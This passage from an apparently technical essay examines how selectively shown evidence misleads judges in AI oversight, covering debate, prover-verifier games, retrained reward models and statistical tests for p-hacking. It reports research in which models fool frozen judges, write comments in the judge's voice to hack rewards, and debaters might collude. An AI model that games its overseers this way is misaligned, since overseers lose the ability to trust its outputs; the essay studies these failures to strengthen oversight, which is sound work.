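In some of these errors, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement and then trusted the debater who made it. In others, it asked about an honest debater's claim, got a misleading "no" and turned against that debater. Even without such errors, fact-checking is a poor defence against selected evidence because every selected item is true, so a judge would do better to ask what other evidence is in the pool.

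### When opposition fails

When two opposed parties each select evidence in their own favour, the biases cancel only if they are about equally strong. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that uses the difference between the two sides' most favourable evidence with a neutral court that uses the average of a sample. The parties are better informed, but the neutral court is impartial, and neither system is always better.

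An imbalance can bias a naive judge who averages the highest item from one side's pool and the lowest from the other's. In the examples here, the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normal and each pool holds ten items, the two errors cancel on average. If the high side has 100 items and the low side has ten, the verdict is 0.48 too high on average. With exponential noise, it is 0.51 too high even when both sides have ten items, because the highest values lie much further from the average than the lowest.

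Giving both sides equal exposure still produces a wrong verdict if one side's evidence is more variable. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, the truth is 4 and the high side's studies are spread 2.25 times as widely as the low side's. Equal exposure gives a verdict of 4.3, and the right split would give the high side only 31% of the exposure. If the low side's studies are more variable when the truth is 6, no fixed split gives the right verdict both when the truth is 4 and when it is 6.

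Extreme claims can also gain an advantage when both sides interpret the same evidence. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) find in *Adversarial Decision Making* that when a court can't perfectly tell which interpretation is more likely, it favours the party with the less likely, more extreme one. This bias disappears as the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart, or as the amount of evidence grows.

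A more basic problem is that the two parties may not be opposed. Cao and Sun assume that one side always wants a higher verdict and the other a lower one. But two teams at the same company may both want a release to go ahead, and Kovařík and Carey list collusion among the ways debate could fail. Parties that don't collude can still share blind spots. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were copies of the model that wrote the answer, and they erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers rather than by inventing objections. A tester can measure such blind spots by planting known flaws and counting how many the critic reports.

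Real opponents may also leave out the same fact. If two developers are competing for a contract and both systems leak user data, neither developer gains by mentioning the leaks to a judge who must choose one of them. The judge needs the option of rejecting both. Moderate evidence can also be left out. Cao and Sun find that if advocates can transfer even a small part of their unused exposure, each side withholds items that only slightly favour it, so the record looks more polarised than the pool of available evidence.

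An opponent also can't reveal what it doesn't know. If only the developer has the full log of an AI agent's work, the opponent can't point to the line that shows sabotage.

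## Retraining the judge on selected evidence

Retraining is meant to remove a judge's errors, whereas adding an opponent only makes them harder to exploit. A builder lets the parties select evidence to sway the current judge, labels each resulting display with the true answer, updates the judge on those displays, and repeats. This is *on-policy* training, because the judge learns from evidence that the parties select in response to its current behaviour.

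To write the objective, let θ stand for the judge's adjustable parameters, and let D(x, θ) be the display that the selectors choose for case x when they face that judge. Training looks for the θ that minimises

average over cases of loss(verdict of judge θ on D(x, θ), true answer for x)

The loss is usually *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the true answer. Training on random evidence has the same form, except that the display doesn't depend on θ. With selected evidence, θ appears twice, so each update changes both the judge's output for a given display and which display it gets next.

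A small example shows how the evidence a developer selects can change when the judge is retrained. Suppose a developer has ten test results and one outside audit for each system, and may show the judge only one of these items. Half of all systems are safe. A safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and the audit with probability 0.8. An unsafe system passes each test, and the audit, with probability 0.6.

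| Judge | Probability of safety after a passed test | Probability of safety after a passed audit | What developers then show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random items | 60% | 57% | A passed test |
| Retrained once | 50% | 57% | A passed audit if they have one, otherwise a passed test |
| Retrained twice | 33% | 57% | The same as before |

With ten tests, nearly every system has a pass to show, so the first retraining teaches the judge to ignore a passed test. The retraining data contains no selected audits, so the judge's estimate for audits doesn't change, and developers whose systems passed the audit show that instead. Now only systems that failed the audit show a test, and the second retraining teaches the judge to count a passed test against a system. After that, developers have no reason to change again. The judge's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but a builder who stopped after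 one round would have a judge that still ignored passed tests when they had become a sign of a failed audit.

### What retraining did for the image judges

The 2026 image study ran this loop on its grids of 36 cells. At each step the agents searched for their best displays against the current judge, and the judge then took one small step towards the true label with those displays held fixed. The study argues that this is ordinary gradient descent almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the judge usually leaves the agents' choices unchanged. But where two displays are tied, a tiny change can switch an agent to a display that the judge reads much worse, so the argument doesn't guarantee steady progress. In practice, the study had no trouble with stability.

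The table compares the retrained judges under consultancy with the frozen judge's results.

| Dataset | Frozen judge, consultancy | Frozen judge, average over all masks | Retrained judge, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, judge doesn't see the claim | 90.44% | 93.53% | 95.79% |
| MNIST, judge sees the claim | 90.44% | 93.53% | 94.42% |
| FashionMNIST whitened, judge sees the claim | 50.62% | 72.50% | 75.46% |

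Retraining may not account for all of these gains. The consultant facing the retrained judge scored 1,296 random masks per image, about 2% of the 58,905 searched by the consultant facing the frozen judge. The frozen judge did worse when the consultant searched more masks, so part of the improvement may come from the weaker search. The frozen judge also never saw the agent's claim, and the judges that did see it used a different network. A clean test would pair both judges with the same consultant, searching the same number of masks.

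A side experiment compared a retrained judge with a judge trained on random masks, using the same basic network and 1,296 masks for each. On whitened FashionMNIST, consultancy with the retrained judge reached 76.58% accuracy, against 64.60% for averaging the other judge's verdicts. On CIFAR10 the figures were 46.98% and 46.14%. Averaging random samples worked better with a frozen judge, but if the judge can be retrained, selected evidence may work much better, at least on some kinds of data.

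Raising the consultant's search budget from 324 masks to 1,296 also raised the retrained judges' accuracy on whitened FashionMNIST, from 73.57% to 76.58%. But each judge was tested with the same budget it had trained against, so the result doesn't show how a judge trained against a weak selector performs against a strong one.

In debates where the judge didn't see the claim, the researchers compared judges that knew which side had revealed each cell with control judges that saw the cells in shuffled order. On MNIST, when each side picked two cells, the informed judge was right 92.30% of the time and the control 86.98%. The gap was wider when the sides alternated single cells, at 85.19% against 73.67%. Most of this advantage disappeared once the judge could see the claim, so the informed judge may have been using its knowledge of who revealed each cell mainly to guess what the first agent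 was arguing for.

Under the study's symmetric rule, both agents name a class before the cells appear, and each tries to raise its own class above the other's. If the first agent's class is too strong to beat, the opponent does best by naming the same one. The payoff is then zero whatever the cells show, so neither agent has a reason to reveal anything useful.

On MNIST, the judge's accuracy under this rule fell to about 58%, slightly below the 60.59% that a random mask gives, although the first agent's answer was right 88.62% to 93.80% of the time. Letting the opponent name its class only after all the cells were visible raised the judge's accuracy to 87.83% with two cells each. Showing the judge the claim also prevented the drop, because the judge could simply read the agent's answer.

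The researchers dropped one design in which the judge learned only to say whether the agent's claim was correct. With ten of the thirteen judges, the agent's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, and the highest accuracy with any of the other three was 20.4%. The judge's training loss still fell steadily.

A plausible reason is that reliably wrong claims are easy to grade. If claims are right one time in ten, a judge that always says "10%" has a cross-entropy of 0.33. If claims are right three times in four, a judge that always says "75%" has a worse cross-entropy of 0.56. The researchers recommend training the judge to give a probability for every possible answer, so that it can't reduce its loss by making the agent useless. This is straightforward for ten digits but much harder for open-ended questions.

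### The dispute over freezing the judge

Irving and colleagues froze their judge so that nobody would need to know the truth during the game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did the same with language models. They had correct answers to their mathematics problems but used them only to measure results. They reasoned that anyone with correct answers would train the model on them directly and wouldn't need a judge.

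The 2026 image researchers object that a frozen judge is not the judge that debate theory assumes. The theory's judge is limited only by its computing power and knows that opposed parties chose the evidence. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge mistakes selected cells for random ones, it may be succeeding for reasons outside the theory. Their own results support this worry, since with retrained judges that saw the claim, the best debate result on whitened FashionMNIST was 76.23%, hardly above consultancy's 75.46%.

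Freezing the judge is the right way to test what happens when nobody can correct it. Retraining the judge shows how well a protocol could work with a judge adapted to it, which helps to show whether poor results come from the protocol or the judge. The image researchers accept that their retraining loop is not a realistic form of oversight, because real judging ultimately relies on people, who can't be trained this way.

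The frozen judges also learned from labelled images, but they were shown random pixels. A builder with labelled cases can instead train the judge on selected evidence, then freeze it and use it on unlabelled cases. This works only if what the judge learned carries over to new cases and new selectors.

Human verdicts are another possible source of labels. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict how people would judge a debate, to save human time. A judge trained this way can learn from selected evidence even when nobody knows the truth, but it may also learn the selection neglect of the people it imitates.

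### Evidence from language models

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used such a judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained GPT-4-Turbo once on people's verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without that training, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They then kept the judge fixed while smaller models learned to persuade it with quotations from a story it couldn't read.

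Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Training the consultant made it more persuasive but didn't make the judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues also tested the models with GPT-4o, a judge the models hadn't trained against. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, but the consultants' correlated at only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one judge, even though that judge had trained on other consultants' transcripts.

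Prover-verifier games retrain the judge repeatedly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version developed at OpenAI, in which a large model writes solutions to school mathematics problems and a small verifier scores them. The large model earns rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do. In each round, a fresh copy of the verifier trains on labelled solutions from all earlier rounds, and the large model then trains against it. In the sneaky role, the model can invent false steps, so the game tests retraining in general rather than selection among true items.

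The sneaky model needed more and more training to fool the verifier. To check that this wasn't specific to the setup, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the initial round, no attacker found a successful strategy within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the large model's computing budget. A verifier with a thousandth of the budget remained vulnerable to two of the attackers until the fourth round of retraining. A verifier as large as its opponent did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky model could predict its mistakes more easily.

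Another reward scheme produced no consistent improvement from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics. An oversight judge could make the same mistake if, say, every misleading display in its training data came from one selector with recognisable habits.

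The method also made the solver less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this by fixing the solver and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. Kim and Lee's system solved 56.9% of test problems, compared with 22.3% for their reproduction of the older method. They gave each new round twice the weight of the previous one in the verifier's training data. The sneaky model needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, but they report only two rounds and no separate attackers.

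Similar evidence comes from *reward models*, which score a language model's answers while it trains. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that a reward model trained on early, mediocre answers can become miscalibrated once answers start to score highly. Developers usually fix this by having people label new answers and retraining the reward model on them, which is effective but expensive. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that language models tend to exploit the reward model less over successive rounds of retraining. In *Cooper* (2025), the accuracy of a model trained against a fixed reward model collapsed after about 120 steps, from 58% to below 52% on a mathematics test, while its reward rose almost to the maximum. When the reward model was updated during training, accuracy kept improving and ended at 58.05%.

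*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that retraining a reward model on the exploits already discovered did not prevent further exploitation in counselling and creative writing. The old and new reward models had almost the same accuracy on an ordinary test set (78.48% and 78.61%). Penalties discovered and updated during training worked better.

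Kenton and colleagues doubt that continually updating the judge will keep working as models grow more capable, and they trained a critic to oppose the model instead. Without the critic, the model learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. With the critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. But the critic learned to exploit the judge's preference for long messages until the researchers limited its word count.

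They didn't compare this with a retrained judge. In a separate experiment with labels, though, the critic's model was easier to train to judge than to persuade. It learned to classify solutions accurately when they trained it as a judge, but made only slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth.

### Where retraining runs out

Trusted labels mostly exist for cases that people can already check. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where ground truth is very hard to collect, and they didn't test whether it carries over there. Elasky and colleagues note that human labels are expensive and that people often supply them in advance. In the audit example, labels from the first round would describe displays that developers were about to stop using.

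A retrained judge can also fit one selector too closely. In the safety-check example, a judge retrained on the best five of six results would learn to assign a 79% chance of safety when it sees five passes. If developers then ran twenty checks and still showed the best five, the correct probability would be 50%, but the judge could not detect the change.

Retraining can cause the opposite error, where the judge underestimates safety. A judge retrained on the best five of ten checks learns to assign a 0.1% chance of safety to a display with one failure. If an honest developer ran only five checks and showed all of them, the correct probability would be 56%. The judge could learn to distinguish these cases if it were told how each display was produced and if this varied in training.

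A less obvious danger is that judges learn to trust claims. When the retrained image judges saw the agent's claim, their accuracy matched the agent's to within noise in every condition, and the researchers concluded that the judges had mostly learned to adopt the claim. Adopting it worked because the judges also learned to lower their scores when the visible cells contradicted a claim, so the agent usually did best by naming the true class. A developer who always claims that a system is safe, whether or not it is, might easily mislead a judge that had learned to trust claims from more flexible selectors.

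### Testing with held-out selectors

A builder can check for these failures by keeping some selectors out of training. The builder should split the labelled cases into separate sets for training the judge, training the selectors and running the final test. The hardest labelled cases should go in the test set, because they are the nearest available substitute for cases that nobody can label. After retraining, the builder freezes the judge and gives each selector below full access to the judge's scores.

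| Selector in the final test | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| The same kind as in training, but built afresh against the finished judge | The judge learned to resist particular selectors, not the method |
| The same kind, with ten and then a hundred times as much search | The judge is safe only up to the pressure it trained under |
| One that must argue for a false verdict | The judge relies too much on claims |
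| One with a different search method or reward | The judge recognises a style of selection |
| A random draw, described as random | The judge has become suspicious of everything |

The builder should test the original frozen judge with the same selectors on the same cases, which gives the controlled comparison missing from the image study. If retraining helps against selectors used in training but not against held-out ones, the builder should make the training mix more varied and reserve new selectors for the next test.

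A judge can look robust against the selectors used during its training but fail against new ones, so it is important to test it with newly built selectors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which learned reward functions failed when researchers trained a new model on them from scratch. Its own repaired reward functions mostly passed that test. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, performance deteriorated when the new model trained for many more steps than were used during the repair.

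Scripted selectors are easy to run but are a weak test of a judge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked answers to difficult science questions while a stronger model defended wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers when the stronger model simply argued its case, and 9.1% when the stronger model was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. According to the paper, these two fixed strategies don't show how often an adaptive one would succeed.

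The main result to report is the share of false cases each selector gets past the judge, and how much search it needed. If a selector fails on all 300 false cases, its true success rate is probably below 1%. That limit applies only to that selector, with that amount of search, on cases like those in the test.

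## Detecting selection from the results that are shown

Retraining a judge requires labelled cases and access to the selectors. Readers of a scientific literature usually have neither, so researchers have developed tests for selection that use only the published results. Each test compares those results with a pattern that honest reporting should produce. All of the tests need many results, because a single selected result can look exactly like one that was reported honestly.

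### Funnel plots

A *funnel plot* has one point for each study. The horizontal axis shows the estimated effect, and the vertical axis shows the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the estimate's random error. Large studies have small standard errors and cluster near the true effect, while small studies scatter widely, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers withhold small studies with disappointing results, part of one side of the funnel will be missing.

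*Egger's regression* tests for this gap by fitting a line, with more weight on the precise studies:

estimate = a + b × standard error

If precision is unrelated to the size of the effect, honest reporting gives a slope b of zero. The intercept a is the estimate that a perfectly precise study would give.

Suppose a treatment has no effect, and journals publish a study only if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. The published estimates will then average 2.34 standard errors. Studies with a standard error of 0.1 will report an average effect of 0.23, and those with a standard error of 0.4 will report 0.94. A line fitted to the estimates against their standard errors will have a slope of 2.34 and an intercept of zero, which is the true effect.

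A lopsided funnel can have causes other than selection. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues, 2026) examines 291 estimates of how much school closures set pupils back. The slope of the estimates against their standard errors was statistically significant, but this may be because small and large studies measured different effects. The estimates were also expressed in standard deviations of test scores. That standard deviation is used to calculate both the estimate and its standard error, so the two can be correlated without any selection.

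A related correction, which uses the squared standard error, raised the estimated loss from 0.140 to 0.245 standard deviations. If researchers had mainly withheld small losses, the correction should have lowered the estimate. The two methods Luskova and colleagues prefer, which rely less on the funnel's shape, estimate the loss at about 0.12.

Pass rates have a similar problem. On a 50-item test, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for a pass rate of 80% and 2.8 points for a pass rate of 96%. Honest reports would therefore show a slope when pass rates are plotted against standard error, with the best scores looking the most precise. Plotting pass rates against the number of test items avoids this.

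### Jumps at a threshold

Many researchers want a *t-statistic* (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 1.96, because in large samples that means a p-value below 0.05. A *caliper test*, which the political scientists Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra used in 2008, counts the t-statistics just above and just below that threshold. Results reported without selection should split about evenly if the window around the threshold is narrow enough.

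*On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) applied this test to 80 t-statistics from 45 political science studies. Too many results fell on the significant side, and the test's p-value ranged from 3% to 7% depending on the width of the window. An analyst who chose the window after seeing the data could have reached either conclusion at the 5% level.

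The test best detects p-hacking that moves a result in small steps, which Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) call "slow" p-hacking in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* For example, a researcher might adjust which outliers to drop until the result just passes. Results adjusted this way pile up at the threshold. "Fast" p-hacking, such as repeating a whole experiment, changes the p-value by large amounts, so the successful result can land well past the threshold.

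Rounding can also create a pile of p-values just below 0.05. In *Detecting p-hacking*, Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019) reanalysed 50,078 tests that Abel Brodeur and colleagues had collected from 641 papers in three leading economics journals. They found 427 t-statistics of exactly 2, which is what an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 gives. A t-statistic of 2 has a p-value of 0.046.

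Four of their six tests indicated p-hacking in the full set of published figures. None did after they replaced each rounded figure with a random value that would round to it. The spike might still contain some p-hacking, but the tests could not distinguish it from rounding.

True effects can also produce a hump near 1.96, for example if many studies have similar sample sizes and examine effects of similar strength. A caliper test can then give a false positive even with perfectly recorded data.

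### P-curve

*P-curve* looks only at significant results. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *P-Curve*, reasoned that any p-value below 0.05 is potentially publishable, so the distribution of those p-values can be informative even if all the others are missing. The shape depends on what produced them:

- **No effect.** The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05.
- **A real effect.** Most of the p-values are close to zero. If studies have a 46% chance of reaching significance, there are about six p-values below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05. If the chance is 79%, there are about 18.
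- **P-hacking that stops at significance.** The p-values can pile up just below 0.05.

To test for a real effect, the analyst divides each significant p-value by 0.05. This gives the chance that a significant p-value would be at least that small if there were no effect. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the results are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8. Their product is 0.00064, and three random values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would have a product that small only 2.3% of the time. Selective reporting alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

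P-curve tests whether selection could account for *all* of the evidence, not whether any selection took place. A judge might find this test more useful, since it often has to decide what evidence is left after allowing for selection. But the test is reliable only if every significant result had the same chance of being reported.

A researcher who reports the best of several analyses breaks that condition. If someone runs twenty independent tests of a nonexistent effect and reports the smallest p-value, that p-value is more than twice as likely to be below 0.01 as between 0.04 and 0.05. In a p-curve analysis, this skew toward small values would count as a sign of a real effect.

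*Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool* (Erdfelder and Heck, 2019) describes a survey of more than a thousand psychologists that points to the same problem. In it, 52% said they would submit a study for publication if its p-value was 0.0032, but only 34% if it was 0.0432.

The opposite shape can be misleading too. Some researchers run both a simple test and a more powerful one that adjusts for background differences. If the simple test is significant, they report only that one. Erdfelder and Heck argue that this removes the strongest results from the published adjusted tests, whose p-values can then pile up just below 0.05 even if every effect is real and nobody p-hacked.

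In 2015 the inventors of p-curve changed how it combines p-values, so that one extremely small value could not decide the outcome. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, show that the new method is instead too sensitive to values near the cutoff. Three studies with test statistics of 4, 3.4 and 1.964 give a combined p-value of 0.048, which counts as evidence of a real effect. Rounding the last statistic to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198.

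The 2015 version of p-curve also added a second cutoff at 0.025, so making one result stronger can turn a positive conclusion into a negative one. Even a valid positive conclusion means only that at least one study has a real effect, although users often apply it to a whole literature. Morey and Davis-Stober recommend against using p-curve.

In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025) accepts that p-curve has these properties but argues that they rarely matter. In simulations, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened the overall result in 0.2% to 2.8% of runs. A study with a 35% chance of significance has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value between 0.04988 and 0.05. The p-curve app also shows how the result changes when the user drops the most extreme values.

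This defence works well when chance produces the p-values, but less well when an interested party picks them. A critic could cancel a developer's strong results by adding one true result with a p-value of 0.0499. The older method resists this, but a developer can sway it with one result that has a very small p-value. For example, if one p-value is 0.000001 and four are 0.045, the combined p-value is 0.012 with the older method and 0.68 with the newer one.

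P-curve also has a version that estimates how likely studies are to succeed if repeated. According to Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve?* (2026), which favours a rival method, this version predicted that 91% of the replications in a large psychology project would succeed, but only 36% did.

### The shape that honest p-values must have

A full p-curve includes the nonsignificant results as well. Elliott and colleagues worked out what shapes it can take without p-hacking or publication bias, whatever the true effects are. The height of the curve at a given p-value is the likelihood ratio for the true effect against no effect. For a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic,

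height = exp(h × c − h²/2)

where c is the test statistic that gives this p-value, and h is the average statistic that such a study would produce.

A larger p-value means a smaller c, so for any positive effect the height falls as the p-value rises. If h is 2, the height is 14.2 at a p-value of 0.01, 3.6 at 0.05 and 1.8 at 0.10. If there is no effect, the curve is flat. Studies in a literature have different effects, but their combined curve is an average of curves that never rise, so it can't rise either. A hump just below 0.05 is therefore a sign of selection, provided rounding didn't cause it.

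The same formula limits how high the curve can go. At any p-value, the curve is highest when h equals c, where its height is exp(c²/2). At 0.05 this height is 3.9, so at most about 3.9% of honestly reported p-values can fall in a band 0.01 wide around 0.05. The curve must also become less steep as it falls. These limits can help detect researchers who report the smallest of several p-values, because that practice may produce a smooth, falling curve that is too high in places.

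Even without selection, results can break these rules. For example, one-sided tests can produce a rising curve if many of the true effects go in the opposite direction to the one tested.

The tests may also need a lot of data. Elliott and colleagues applied them to about 352,000 p-values from medical and health papers, after correcting for rounding, and found that the curve rose where it should not. When they used only one p-value per paper, about 57,000 in total, they no longer detected a rise.

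### A small example, and how many results it takes

Suppose a developer's reports over several years include 16 p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, each for a claimed improvement in safety:

- **Below 0.05:** 0.041, 0.042, 0.043, 0.044, 0.046, 0.046, 0.047, 0.047, 0.048, 0.048, 0.049, 0.049
- **Above 0.05:** 0.052, 0.054, 0.057, 0.059

If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 12 out of 16 falling below would be

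(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 3.8%

The numbers in the numerator count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 results below the threshold. By the usual standard, this is significant evidence of selection.

But if the improvements are real, the p-curve falls, so honestly reported results don't split evenly. With h equal to 2, about 55% of the results in this range should be below 0.05, and the chance of 12 or more falling below it rises to 8.5%.

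The binomial test that Elliott and colleagues use avoids this problem by using only p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Because the curve can't rise under honest reporting, at most half of these should be in the upper half of the range. Here 8 of the 12 are, but at least that many would be there by chance 19% of the time, so little evidence against the developer remains.

To see how many results a caliper test needs, suppose that no improvement is real, so honest results do split evenly. The developer then nudges some of the results that narrowly missed 0.05 to just below it. If s is the share that ends up below, an 80% chance of detecting the excess at the 5% level requires roughly

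n = [(0.82 + 0.84 × √(s × (1 − s))) / (s − 0.5)]²

results between 0.04 and 0.06. With no real effects, only 2% of all p-values fall in that range.

| Near misses nudged below 0.05 | Share below 0.05 | Results needed between 0.04 and 0.06 | Results needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 75% | 23 | 1,150 |
| One in three | 67% | 54 | 2,700 |
| One in five | 60% | 150 | 7,500 |
| One in ten | 55% | 620 | 31,000 |

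With only 16 results in the range, the test would miss even the most blatant case in the table 37% of the time.

The chance of detecting p-hacking depends as much on how researchers p-hack as on the number of results. In *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022), Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich simulated literatures of 5,000 p-values each. No effect was real, and half of the researchers p-hacked. The table shows how often three tests detected the p-hacking. A test with no ability to detect it would still report it by chance up to about 5% of the time.

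| What the researchers did | Binomial test, 0.04 to 0.05 | Test for a jump at 0.05 | Combined shape test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried different control variables and stopped at significance | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| Tried every set of control variables and reported the smallest p-value | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, with journals ten times as likely to publish significant results | 3% | 95% | 99.9% |

The tests could hardly detect researchers who always reported the smallest p-value until publication bias was added. They generally can't distinguish p-hacking from publication bias, so a strong test result may not be much evidence of p-hacking.

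### Selection that leaves no trace

Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves that some kinds of selection produce exactly the same distribution of t-statistics as honest reporting of different effects. More data or a better test therefore can't always make selection detectable.

One example is a researcher who runs two tests of the same effect and reports the larger t-statistic. The reported figure is the true effect plus the larger of two random errors. Suppose the true effects vary between studies in the same way as a single random error. An honest literature, in which each study has one ordinary error, could then produce the same distribution of figures if its true effects varied like the larger of two errors. Readers see only the sum of effect and error, so they cannot tell the two literatures apart from the reported figures.

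This also applies to a developer who always shows the best of ten independent runs. Faridani's general condition implies that the selection is undetectable if the true scores of the developer's systems include normally distributed variation at least 0.95 times as large as the noise in one run.

Other kinds of selection are undetectable whatever the true effects are. Suppose every effect in a literature is zero, and researchers report standard errors half as large as they should be. Then 33% of two-sided tests are significant instead of 5%, but the t-statistics look exactly like those from a literature with correct standard errors and a mixture of small and large effects.

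Selection that depends on a sharp threshold always leaves a jump, but the jump can be too small to detect. Faridani shows that when true effects vary over a continuous range, no valid test has any useful power if the share of p-hackers is comparable to 1/√n, where n is the number of results. With 10,000 results, that share is about 1%.

Faridani also offers a new test, which measures how far the observed distribution of t-statistics is from the nearest one that honest reporting could produce. Given enough data, it detects every kind of selection that can be detected from t-statistics. It found distortions in economics papers using each of four research methods, but none in 17,680 tests from large medical trials. The medical result is only weak evidence of honest reporting, because the test would miss selection that can't be detected from t-statistics.

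### What an AI judge can borrow

These methods can work for an overseer who knows the threshold and has comparable scores from many cases. Suppose each new system must score at least 90% on a safety benchmark. A developer who reruns the benchmark until a system passes will report too many scores just above 90%. The same could happen at 80% if an AI judge approves any system it rates at least 80% likely to be safe, and developers keep revising what they show the judge until it approves. An overseer who keeps every score, including the failures, can check for a jump in the number of scores at either threshold.

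Some details of these detection methods need changing. On a 20-item benchmark, scores can only be multiples of 5%, so a spike at exactly 90% may not be a sign of selection. When a developer hopes a test will find no problem, p-values just *above* 0.05 are the suspicious ones.

Under honest reporting, a p-curve can't rise, but no similar rule holds for the distribution of benchmark scores or a judge's confidence. An overseer with the full evidence pools from past cases can learn what shape to expect from honest reporting by scoring random displays drawn from those pools. Re-running an AI agent could provide a similar comparison.

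An overseer can also look for scores that vary too little. Suppose a developer reports on the same system many times, and single-run scores are known to have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If each report gives the best of ten runs, the reported scores will have a standard deviation of only 0.59. About 15 reports would usually be enough to notice this. The check fails for reports on different systems, because real differences between them can make up for the missing variation.

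None of these tests can tell whether the evidence for a single verdict was selected when that evidence is a few pieces of text. Excerpts from an agent's log have no standard errors, common scale or threshold. Even five numerical scores are barely enough for a caliper test. If all five fall just above the pass mark, the p-value is 1/32, or 3.1%, and no other split is significant at the 5% level.

A record of past cases can still help with a single verdict by informing the judge's prior on the selection rule. Suppose the number of a developer's earlier scores jumps at the pass mark. When that developer shows the judge five passes, the judge should assign a higher probability to their having come from a large pool of evidence, although working out how much higher requires a statistical model of the selection. A record with no jump is much weaker evidence against selection, because a developer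 who always shows the best of ten runs might also have no jump.

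## Correcting for selection with a statistical model

Detection tests can show that somebody selected a set of results, but an overseer also needs to know what those results support after correcting for the selection. A selection model estimates both the effect and the selection rule from the same results. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) traces the approach to the statistician Larry Hedges, who worked out in 1984 how to estimate an effect when journals publish only significant results. Later versions allow for journals that also publish nonsignificant results at a lower rate, which the model estimates.

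### The weight-function model

*Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) treats the chance of selection as a step function of the p-value. The chance is constant within each range of p-values and jumps at cutoffs such as 0.05. *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size* (Vevea and Hedges, 1995) bases selection on one-tailed p-values, which also depend on the direction of a result.

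To derive the model, let f(y) be the ordinary density of a study's estimate y, and let w(y) be the chance that readers see the study if it finds y. The density of results that both occur and reach readers is f(y) × w(y). Dividing by the overall chance that the study reaches readers gives

density of a shown result y = f(y) × w(y) / A

where A is the average of w(y) over every result the study could have produced. In these models f is normal. Its mean is the average effect, and its variance is the study's squared standard error plus the variance of the true effects between studies. With a step function, A is a short sum: for each range of p-values, the chance that the study lands there times the weight for that range. The analyst multiplies these densities over all the shown studies and looks for the average effect, spread and weights that make the product largest.

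Dividing by A corrects the estimate. If the true effect is small, most results stay hidden, so A is small and dividing by it raises the likelihood of a small effect.

Doubling every weight also doubles A, so the density doesn't change. Analysts can therefore estimate only *relative* weights from the shown results, and they usually set the weight for significant results to 1. For the same reason, hiding half of all results at random doesn't change the distribution of the shown results.

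### A worked example

Suppose the true effect is one standard error in every study, so results measured in standard errors are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Readers see every result above 1.96 and a tenth of the others. For 10,000 studies the steps are:

1. The chance of a result above 1.96 is 0.1685, so 1,685 results are significant and 8,315 are not.
2. The normal density at the cutoff, 0.96 standard deviations above the mean, is 0.2516. The significant results average 1 + 0.2516/0.1685 = 2.49, and the others average 1 − 0.2516/0.8315 = 0.70.
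3. Readers see all 1,685 significant results and about 832 of the others. Their average is (1,685 × 2.49 + 832 × 0.70) / 2,517 = 1.90.
4. To undo the selection, the analyst counts each nonsignificant result ten times. The average becomes (1,685 × 2.49 + 8,320 × 0.70) / 10,005 = 1.00, which is the true effect.

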